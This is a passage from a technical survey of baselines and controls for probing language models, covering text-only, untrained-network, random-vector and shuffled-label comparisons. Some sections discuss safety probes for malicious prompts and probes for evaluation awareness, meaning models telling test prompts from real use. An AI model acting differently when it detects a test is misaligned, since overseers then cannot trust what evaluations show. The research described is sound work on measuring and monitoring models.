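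The size of the vectors matters too. ELMo's input vectors have 512 numbers and those of its next layer have 1,024. The input layer scored lower at every training size. But when Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of each input vector by repeating it, the input layer beat the next layer until the training set exceeded 2,048 examples. The repetition added no information, so with these smaller training sets, part of the apparent benefit of context came from having more numbers. With all the data, the repetition made almost no difference (the input layer scored 72.7% without it and 72.9% with it, against 85.7% for the next layer).

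### Control functions and the gain from context

The comparison with the input layer also has an information-theoretic version. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* defines a control function, c, which takes a word's representation in context and removes information from it. In the experiments, c finds out which word the representation belongs to and replaces it with a fixed vector for that word, so that the context is lost. If T is the label and R the representation, the gain is

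G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once R is known. Applying a function to R can't add information, so the true gain is never negative.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so the researchers estimated each H with a trained probe. A probe's average log loss on test data overestimates the remaining uncertainty, but a better probe overestimates it less. They therefore trained 50 networks of varying size for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. The estimated gain is the difference between two overestimates, so it can be negative if the overestimate from R is larger than the one from c(R).

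They compared a multilingual version of BERT with two kinds of fixed word vector on eleven languages. FastText vectors are trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. One-hot vectors only identify the word, so a probe has to learn everything else about it from the labelled data. The gains in the table are percentages of H(T), the uncertainty about the label before anything is known.

| Language | Training words | Part of speech, gain over fastText | Part of speech, gain over one-hot | Grammatical relation, gain over fastText |
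|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −2.0% | 14.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| English | 203,762 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −2.0% | 17.1% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 295,899 | 8.8% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 4.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −3.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.1% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
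| Turkish | 37,769 | −4.2% | 17.1% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 8.0% |

BERT beat the fastText control on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat the control on grammatical relations in all eleven, but the largest margin was 12%, in English. The paper concludes that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that part of speech is a poor task for studying context because most words are barely ambiguous.

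Measuring the gains as a share of the total entropy, H(T), makes them look smaller than they are. For English grammatical relations, H(T) is 4.48 bits. The fastText control leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45. BERT's gain of 0.55 bits is 12% of H(T) but more than half of the uncertainty the control left.

The two control columns also show that these estimates measure more than information. FastText and one-hot vectors both depend only on the word, so if every word has its own vector, they contain the same information about the label, and BERT's true gain over each is the same. Yet the estimated gains in Tamil are −3.5% and 31.4%. The difference must come from how well a probe can learn from each kind of vector with 6,329 labelled words. The paper likewise attributes its negative gains to limited training data and calls for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract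 a property.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting scores can also mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different information. Suppose 90% of words carry their usual part of speech and 10% are exceptions. A baseline that uses only each word's usual label scores 90%. Suppose also that a representation encodes the correct label for the exceptions but contains no information about the other words. If a probe on this representation guesses the most common label for those other words and is right for one in seven, it scores about 23%. The difference of −67 points suggests that the representation is nearly useless, but it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks, and a probe given both would score 100%.

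Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this kind of case to argue for a different comparison. Let B be the baseline vector, φ(X) the representation of the text X, and Perf the performance of a trained probe. The usual method computes

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B).

Conditional probing instead computes

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the brackets join two vectors end to end. The first probe receives the baseline and the representation together. The second receives the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the representation. The representation loses nothing for lacking what the baseline already provides, and gets no credit for repeating it. In the example, the result is 100 − 90 = 10 points.

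The two methods would agree if the probe were ideal and the baseline were a control function. BERT's contextual vector for a word determines which word it is, so adding the word's own vector would give an ideal probe no new information. But a linear probe may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer, in which case adding the word's own vector makes a difference. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is the reduction in uncertainty that a given family of probes can achieve. They used linear probes and took the network's input layer as the baseline, B.

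On ELMo, the usual method gives 0.20 bits for part of speech at the first layer above the input and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the difference. For grammatical relations, the usual method gives 0.99 and 0.81, and conditional probing gives 1.00 and 0.87. The second layer does hold less usable information about syntax, but some of the apparent loss was information about the words themselves, which the input layer still supplies.

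The effect was similar in RoBERTa, a 12-layer model of the same type as BERT. With the usual subtraction method, information about part of speech declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information the network had added to the input layer lasted much deeper, and that only the information already available at the input declined. The differences between layers also shrank for grammatical relations, but the results for named entities and for whether a review is positive did not change. Subtraction could therefore mislead a researcher who wants to know where a network processes syntax, but it is good enough for some other properties.

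A conditional gain can fall when the data change, even if the representation is no worse. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The right weight for each study depends on its reported sampling error and on a hidden quantity, the variation in true effects between studies. Garg probed for the combined precision of the studies, with the reported sampling errors as the baseline. When sampling error became the main source of variation, the conditional gain in R², the share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The representation still captured about 95% of the gain available from the full input, which had also fallen, from 0.62 to 0.33.

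### Text-only baselines for current language models

Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models encode, namely where places are, whether a statement is true, the position in a game of Othello, and demographic traits of the user. Some claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) report several text baselines for one task in *From Encoding to Generation*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct short descriptions of situations and trained linear probes to identify which of ten emotions each described, with 320 training and 80 test descriptions per emotion. The best layer, chosen without the test data, reached 63.6% accuracy. That is 53.6 points above chance but only 9.0 above a TF-IDF classifier, which reached 54.6%. A probe on the averaged input embeddings scored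 54.5%. The two baselines are so close that they suggest the words alone allow about 55% accuracy with this amount of data.

The 9-point gain is too large to be sampling error on 800 test items, but it is uneven. The probe beat TF-IDF by 10.5 points at telling fury from gratitude (98.0% against 87.5%), but scored 1.1 points below it at telling "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3%). People may not use those last two labels consistently, in which case no method could do much better. The overall gain shows that emotion is easier to predict from the middle layers than from the separate words, but not how much context this takes, because neither baseline includes word order or neighbouring words.

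Text baselines matter most for probes meant to detect unsafe prompts, since a probe that only recognises alarming words adds little to a keyword filter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from benign prompts, with accuracies above 98%. Naive Bayes classifiers trained on counts of words and short word sequences scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The malicious and benign prompts in each test came from different datasets, so a classifier could use differences in style to tell them apart.

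Similar scores don't prove that two classifiers rely on the same cues, especially when both are close to 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrote the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The matching scores suggested that the probes had learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets, and these results are much stronger evidence of it.

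Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used test prompts from XSTest, which makes keywords less helpful by pairing questions such as "How can I kill a person?" with safe ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos trained probes on four language models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Single words gave 0.679 and prompt length 0.508, barely better than chance. On these prompts, the probes clearly used more information than the text classifiers could.

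The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which includes toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. Without retraining, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead fell from 0.18 to 0.03. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A lead over a text baseline on one dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects harm in general.

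The amount of labelled text also matters. Tsatsos had 450 labelled prompts. A text classifier must learn which words are alarming from these alone, while a language model has already learned a great deal about word meanings. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text scored an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,082. Part of a probe's lead over a text classifier trained on a few hundred examples may therefore come from what the language model has already learned about individual words. A probe on the averaged input embeddings, like the one Bollepally and colleagues trained, would help separate the effect of these word meanings from that of its processing of the whole prompt.

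## Probing untrained networks and random vectors

A probe can outperform a text baseline without any help from the network's training, because layers with random weights still combine each word with its neighbours. To measure what training contributes, a researcher gives random weights to a second network of the same design, runs the same sentences through it and trains the same kind of probe on the same labels. The gain from training is the score of the trained network's probe minus the score of this untrained-network baseline.

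### What random weights preserve

An untrained network still has a vector of several hundred random numbers for each word in its vocabulary. Every occurrence of "love" starts from the same vector, and the vectors for two different words are almost never alike, so a probe can learn which vector belongs to which word.

Most of the older studies used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sentence one word at a time. In simplified form, each step computes

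h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1}),

where x_t is the vector of the current word, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word, W and U are tables of weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The new state depends on the current word and, through the old state, on all the earlier ones. It also depends on their order, since a word's contribution passes through U once for every word that follows it. Random weights don't prevent any of this. A random square table of weights almost always has an inverse, so multiplying by it scrambles the information without destroying it, although the trace of a distant word may become very faint. Zhang and Bowman relate their untrained networks to reservoir computing, an older technique in which researchers leave a network random and train only the classifier that reads its states.

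One task from Conneau and colleagues tests for word order by having a probe detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. On averaged word vectors, which contain no information about order, the probe scores 50.8%, about the same as guessing. It scores 70.6% on the untrained BiLSTM-max encoder and 73.7% on the same encoder trained to translate English into French. The encoder therefore gains 19.8 of its 22.9 points over the averaged vectors without any training.

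### Four training objectives and an untrained LSTM

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training objective teaches a network the most about syntax. Earlier comparisons had used networks trained on different texts, so they trained LSTMs on the same collection of news text. They compared four objectives: language modelling, translating English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought), and reproducing the sentence just read (autoencoding). The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, with at most 5 million for translation. For the untrained LSTM, they drew each weight uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1, the same range they used to initialise the other networks, and set the biases (constants added at each step) to zero.

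They then trained probes with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict part of speech and CCG supertags, using all, 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. The table shows results for the networks trained on 5 million sentences, the largest amount available for all four objectives. Each score is the best across the two LSTM layers and across the versions Zhang and Bowman trained (or, for the untrained network, across two random draws).

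| Accuracy in % | Part of speech, all labels | 10% | 1% | CCG supertags, all labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 96.6 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 89.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
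| Per-word majority | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the labels, a language model trained on only 1 million sentences scored 96.4% and 92.5%, beating every network trained on another objective, including a skip-thought network trained on 63 million sentences.

When labels were plentiful, the untrained network scored only 3 points below the language model trained on 63 million sentences in part-of-speech tagging, and 8 points below it in supertagging. With 1% of the labels, those gaps grew to 20 and 22 points, and the untrained network fell below the per-word majority baseline on both tasks. The amount of labelled data can also determine whether training seems to help. On part of speech, the autoencoder was 1.7 points worse than the untrained network with all the labels, but 6.6 points better with 1% of them.

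Zhang and Bowman propose that a probe on the untrained network identifies the neighbouring words and memorizes which combinations go with which label. This works only with a large labelled set, because a small one covers too few combinations. The scores with 1% of the labels fit this explanation. A probe on the untrained network's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, scored 79% on part of speech, while a probe on the first LSTM layer scored 74.5%, even though that layer adds context. Presumably the probe had too few examples to separate the current word from its neighbours.

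To test the explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict, from the network's state at one word, the word a fixed number of places away. The probes chose among about 1,000 words that each occur 100 to 1,000 times in the labelled corpus. They did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. Training made neighbouring words harder to recover but syntax easier, so the trained networks' lead on tagging can't come from a better record of the surrounding words. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained networks capture syntax.

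This is a good argument, but it applies only to the lead. Part of a probe's score on a trained network may still come from neighbouring words, since Kunz and Kuhlmann found that BERT's vectors reveal those words too. The test also left out the most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", which reveal much about the grammar of the words beside them.

Differences between layers can also arise without any training. Earlier work on translation networks had found more information about part of speech in the first layer than in the second. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, the first layer also scored higher, at 93.7% compared with 90.5% for the second. Researchers who compare layers should therefore compute a separate untrained baseline for each one.

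### A task on which training adds nothing

Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another word in half of their sentences, and the probe had to tell the altered sentences from the intact ones. For example, "I wanted to know if it was real or a ploy" became "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful". People got 81.2% right, and a probe on averaged word vectors got 54.2%. The table shows the scores for the three encoder designs, each of which they trained on seven tasks. BiLSTM-max keeps the largest value of each dimension across the sentence, BiLSTM-last keeps only the final state, and the gated convolutional network combines small windows of neighbouring words.

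| Odd word out, accuracy in % | Untrained | Lowest trained | Highest trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| BiLSTM-last | 51.1 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| Gated convolutional network | 61.4 | 66.1 | 73.5 |

Six of the seven trained BiLSTM-max encoders scored between 73.2% and 73.6%. A study without an untrained baseline would have reported that translation teaches a network to notice implausible words, since the score is 23 points above guessing. In fact, training added nothing for this design. But for the convolutional network it added between 4.7 and 12.1 points, and the best trained versions of the two designs scored about the same. The untrained baseline therefore has to match the design of the network under study. (Ties of this kind also occur on part of speech, where one layer of ELMo only matched an untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.)

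Nobody has a good explanation for the 73.3%. Information about position shouldn't help, because the altered word can be anywhere in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that other biases of the architecture are responsible. The score is unlikely to reflect an ability to tell which sentences are plausible. On sentences that people also judged, the probe on the untrained encoder labelled 83% as altered when about 52% were, so its accuracy there was at most 69%. A classifier trained on word counts scored 38.0% on the full test set, and reversing its answers would give 62.0%. The dataset therefore contains statistical regularities that a classifier could use without judging whether a sentence makes sense, and the untrained encoder may pass some of them on to the probe.

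### Word vectors, weight scale and the number of draws

An untrained network's score depends on how researchers build it, including whether they keep pretrained word vectors. Conneau and colleagues kept them, so their baseline isolates what training adds to the layers above. Zhang and Bowman randomized them too, so theirs measures the effect of all the training. When a probe uses only the word vectors, trained and random ones score about the same with plenty of labels, but with 1% of the labels, the vectors from Zhang and Bowman's largest language model scored about 10 points higher than random ones at predicting part of speech. A researcher who has few labels and randomizes the word vectors may therefore credit the network's layers with a gain that comes from information in the trained word vectors about which words are alike.

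The scale of the random weights also matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of randomizing the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the published weights from before the first training step. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and either kept the trained word vectors or replaced those too. The versions with matched variance behaved more like the trained model than the version from before training did, probably because weights can grow a good deal during training. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. If the initial weights are small, each layer changes the vector very little, and a probe on a late layer mostly picks up information about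 the original word. A baseline with matched variance mixes in more context, so it is often the fairer comparison.

One random network may score higher than another by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test that compares the trained network with B random ones. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/(B + 1), so it takes 20 random networks to get below 0.05. With the two that Zhang and Bowman used, the minimum is 0.33. But on the first layer, with all the labels, their two networks differed by only 0.1 points, so a 3-point lead for the trained network is convincing without a formal test. With 1% of the labels, the two differed by up to 1.1 points on supertags, so a 1-point lead there would mean little.

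### Randomized transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the many statistical tests they ran, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the model's internal values correlate (p < 0.05) with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts the review's sentiment better than chance.

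A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations, and the paper treats them as the easy case. The harder case is a probe that scores far above chance but no higher than it does on a random network. Such a score may still reflect information that is present in the network. A random BERT, for example, preserves which words occur in a review, and words such as "wonderful" predict sentiment. But the score is not evidence that training produced this information. The time-series probes of Schumacher and colleagues come close to this case, since a random network accounted for nearly all of their score.

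Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. To check whether the features mean anything, researchers have a language model describe each one and then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for both trained language models and randomized versions of them, using 100 million tokens of text, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while on small models the trained version did better.

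They also kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise, and the scores fell close to chance. With real words, random weights had done about as well as trained ones. The scores evidently depended much more on the model receiving consistent words than on its training.

The features did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. In randomized models, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content. Similarly, if the words alone are enough to predict a property, a probe will do well on an untrained network, and comparing that network with a trained one will reveal little about what training achieved.

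### Four controls called "random"

The word "random" covers several controls that remove very different amounts of information.

| Control | What is random | What the probe can still use | Score to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The weights, with or without the word vectors | Words, their order and their context | Well above the per-word majority if labels are plentiful |
| Fixed random vector per word type | One vector for each word | Which word it is | About the per-word majority |
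| Fresh random vector per token | A new vector for each occurrence | Label frequencies | The majority baseline or lower |
| Random direction in the trained space | The direction along which the researcher reads a score | Whatever varies along that direction | AUROC of 0.5 on average |

Zhang and Bowman's untrained word vectors are fixed random vectors, one per word type. A probe trained on these vectors with all the labels came within 0.3 points of the per-word majority on both tagging tasks. With 1% of the labels, it scored about 3 points below the per-word majority on both, because a probe needs more examples than a lookup table to learn the same associations.

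Giving each token a fresh random vector also removes information about which word it is. "Love" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so what the probe memorizes about vectors in training doesn't apply to the test data. The best the probe can do is ignore the vectors and predict the most common label. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gets the same effect by shuffling the model's own vectors among the training examples, which breaks their link with the labels but keeps their distribution realistic.

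### Random vectors as a baseline

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used fresh random vectors as their only baseline. They labelled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to character, time, space, causality or none of these. A linear probe on BERT's vectors reached 94% accuracy, and a probe on random vectors with the same variance reached 47%. Bei and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

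The label "others" applies to 70.1% of the tokens, so always answering "others" beats the random-vector probe's accuracy by 23 points. The random-vector probe did badly because Bei and colleagues weighted rare labels heavily in training, with causality counting about 150 times as much as "others". The random vectors gave the probe no useful information, so it guessed rare labels far too often. BERT's lead in accuracy is 47 points over the random-vector probe but 24 over the majority baseline. Its lead in macro-F1 is more reliable, since the probe on BERT scored 0.78 and the one on random vectors scored 0.20, close to the 0.16 or so that always answering "others" would give.

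The control rules out label frequencies as the explanation for the result, but the probe may still mostly be recognising words. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character tokens, and all 25 causality tokens come from seven words, such as "therefore" and "because". A fixed random vector for each word would have tested how well a probe can do from word identity alone, and an untrained BERT would have tested whether the probe needs context processed by a trained network. Bei and colleagues plan to add a baseline that uses only parts of speech, which would also help.

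Other researchers subtract the random-vector score from the model's score. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to name the relation between two nouns, such as hypernymy ("robin" and "bird") or holonymy ("leg" and "body"). They also trained the same probes on random vectors and reported the difference in F1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was .25 on hypernymy and .27 on holonymy, which makes holonymy look slightly easier to recover.

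The original scores were .49 and .32, so random vectors must have scored about .24 on hypernymy and .05 on holonymy. Hypernymy makes up 28% of the pairs and holonymy 7%, and a probe that guesses in proportion to these frequencies gets a higher F1 on the more common relation. A higher random score also leaves less room for improvement. Llama's vectors closed about 33% of the gap between the random score and a perfect score on hypernymy and 28% on holonymy, which reverses the order given by subtraction. Subtraction is more useful for detecting scores that reflect only label frequencies. On noun pairs several steps apart, such as "robin" and "animal", the language model LLaDA-8B had an F1 of .37 for hypernymy, which is .02 below the score for random vectors.

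Cao and colleagues' control rules out more than Bei and colleagues' does, because Cao and colleagues split the data so that no word in the test pairs occurs in training in any form. A fixed random vector for each word would therefore be as useless at test time as a fresh one, and memorizing words can't explain the probe's success. The remaining explanation is similarity between words, which fastText vectors also capture. With the random score subtracted, fastText scored .12 on hypernymy, compared with Llama's .25, and .16 on antonymy, compared with Llama's .15. Context and a much larger model seem to have helped with hypernymy but not with antonymy.

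### Random directions in a trained network

Some probes consist of a single direction in the network's vector space, and each vector's projection onto that direction serves as its score. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from those written by ordinary users. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a real user or an evaluator. In six language models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer over ten draws.

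However, random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 whatever the network contains, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, and a random draw is as likely to produce a direction as its reverse. Even if every direction separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, half of the draws would score 1 and the other half 0. The useful information is in the spread of the scores. Heidari and colleagues' draws stayed close to 0.5, which shows that most directions separate the prompts poorly and that their own direction is unusual.

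This test is still easy to pass, since any direction related to some difference between the two sets of prompts will do better than a random one. The benchmark questions differ from the conversations in style and subject as well as in purpose. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked test prompts as more like ordinary use, which would be unexpected if it tracked evaluation alone. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also used random probes, drawn to match the statistics of the trained ones, but added classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens, which can expose superficial differences between datasets that a random direction would miss.

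Random directions were more useful in another of Heidari and colleagues' analyses, which tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how strongly the model's answer suggests that it recognises a test, as rated by another language model. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. With 1,000 prompts, a correlation of that size would be statistically significant by a standard test, but so would 0.134, the highest value from random directions in that model. In four of the six models, the random directions' highest correlation exceeded the probe's. They therefore conclude that the internal distinction does not reliably predict what a model writes about being tested.

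## Control tasks with randomly assigned labels

A control task keeps the network's vectors but replaces the real labels with randomly assigned ones, unlike the comparisons so far, which replace the vectors with simpler or random ones. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorize a label for each word. If a probe does well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar, its score on the real labels is weaker evidence that the representation encodes grammar.

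### Building a control task for part of speech

The construction takes four steps.

1. Draw one random label, C(v), for each word type v in the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang draw from the frequencies of the 45 real tags in the text, so a common tag such as singular noun comes up more often than a rare one.
2. Give every token the label of its type, in both the training and the test data. If "love" draws the label "adverb", every "love" is an adverb, whatever its role in the sentence.
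3. Train a probe with the same design and settings on the same vectors and the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Each word's label is drawn independently, so training on "walk" with the label "preposition" doesn't help the probe predict the label of "run", however similar their vectors are. To succeed, the probe has to identify each word from its vector and output the label it memorized for that word.

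It can't do this for words that never occur in training. If u is the share of test tokens whose word type is new, and guessing the most common label is right for a share m of those tokens, the highest accuracy to expect is

1 − u(1 − m).

Suppose a guess is right one time in seven. The ceiling on control-task accuracy is then 98.2% if 2.1% of the test tokens are new, as in the English data of Belinkov and colleagues, and 94.3% if 6.6% are new, as in their Russian data. The real task has no such ceiling, because the probe can use a word's vector to identify its part of speech even if it has never seen the word. A test set with more new words therefore raises selectivity, even though the probe is no worse at memorizing.

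A probe with high selectivity predicts the real labels much better than arbitrary ones. When selectivity is low, memorization could have produced much of the score, but the probe may still have used something else. Selectivity is not the part of the score that comes from the representation. The per-word majority baseline, for example, doesn't use the representation. It was right about 90% of the time on the real task in Zhang and Bowman's data, and it reaches the ceiling of about 98% on the control task, where no word is ambiguous. Its selectivity is therefore about −8 points, and a share of the score can't be negative.

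### Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on ELMo's first layer above the input. The table gives their part-of-speech results.

| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight table limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
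| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's greater capacity, so the gain is poor evidence that ELMo encodes part of speech in a way a linear probe can't detect. The linear probe can also memorize a good deal, since it labels 71.2% of the control tokens correctly.

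Most of the probe's capacity is unnecessary for the real task. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, could also raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but only at some settings. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not consistently help.

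Training the probe on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang take this to suggest that the real task needs fewer examples than the control task. That is plausible, but fewer sentences contain fewer word types, which lowers the ceiling on control-task accuracy, so part of the increase must come from that.

The paper's second control task is for finding each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. It randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words using a single table of weights, found 89.0% of the real heads and 82.4% of the control ones, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for this probe, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) A probe with one hidden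 layer found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the control ones, a selectivity of −0.7.

The negative value means that memorizing one of three rules per word was slightly easier for this probe than finding real heads. Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is, so selectivities of 26.0 on part of speech and 6.6 on heads don't show that ELMo encodes part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang accept that a less selective probe may be the right choice for finding heads, because its higher accuracy suggests that a bilinear probe misses some syntactic information.

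### Why a near-tie with an untrained network can mislead

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare representations. They trained the same linear probe on ELMo's two layers above the input and on a network that combined ELMo's trained word vectors using random, untrained weights.

| Representation | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
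| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real task, and loses by 0.1 when the probe has a hidden layer. On the control task, which requires the probe to memorize words, accuracy is 10.5 points higher with the untrained network. A probe that can easily identify words can tag most of them correctly without using grammatical information. Layer 2 could therefore provide better access to grammatical information and still score about the same as the untrained network, because the untrained network makes words easier to identify.

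Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 must rely on properties that emerged in training. This conclusion is too strong, because the control task measures how easily a probe can recover word identities, not how much it used them on the real task. Still, other results support their explanation. On the task of finding heads, the bilinear probe scored 84.5% on layer 2 and 79.9% on the untrained network, so training made some syntax easier to recover. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks also fell far behind trained ones when the probe had few labels to memorize.

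The same reasoning applies to ELMo's layers. Several studies had found that layer 1 is better than layer 2 for predicting part of speech, and here its accuracy is 0.6 points higher. But its selectivity is 5.4 points lower, so its higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identities. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

### Shuffling labels example by example

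Many researchers who cite Hewitt and Liang give random labels to individual examples instead of word types. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that a word keep its label wherever it occurs. Without that condition, the control no longer measures memorization. If every example has its own random label, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, so a probe could memorize the training set and still score at chance on held-out examples. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus chance for every probe, regardless of size.

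In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question with five retrieved documents and trained linear probes to predict whether the documents contained one answer, no answer or conflicting answers. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. As expected, it fell to an average of 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013, when they shuffled the labels.

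Huq and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe's performance depends on meaningful labels and that it is not "simply separating arbitrary classes". But a probe that could separate arbitrary classes perfectly in training would also have scored about one third on the test set. Even the spread of the scores is close to the standard deviation expected from guessing on 1,435 test items, √(1/3 × 2/3 / 1,435) = 0.012. Their text baseline is more informative about the probes. A classifier trained on TF-IDF scores reached only 0.356, so the wording of the documents reveals little about their labels.

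Shuffling labels can reveal mistakes in an experiment. If a script accidentally tests the probe on its training examples, a large probe will score well above chance even on shuffled labels. A score at chance makes such a leak less likely but is no evidence about the probe's capacity. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its control labels are independent for each token, which keeps accuracy on them near chance by construction, so the study limits capacity separately by using only linear probes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both shuffled training labels and a classifier on short character sequences, which can reveal surface cues that shuffling can't.

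Other studies treat the shuffled score as a measure of capacity. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity. But on new test questions, no probe can beat 25% except by luck. The probe for the correct answer had a selectivity above 25 points, so it predicts answers well above chance, but its capacity may still have contributed.

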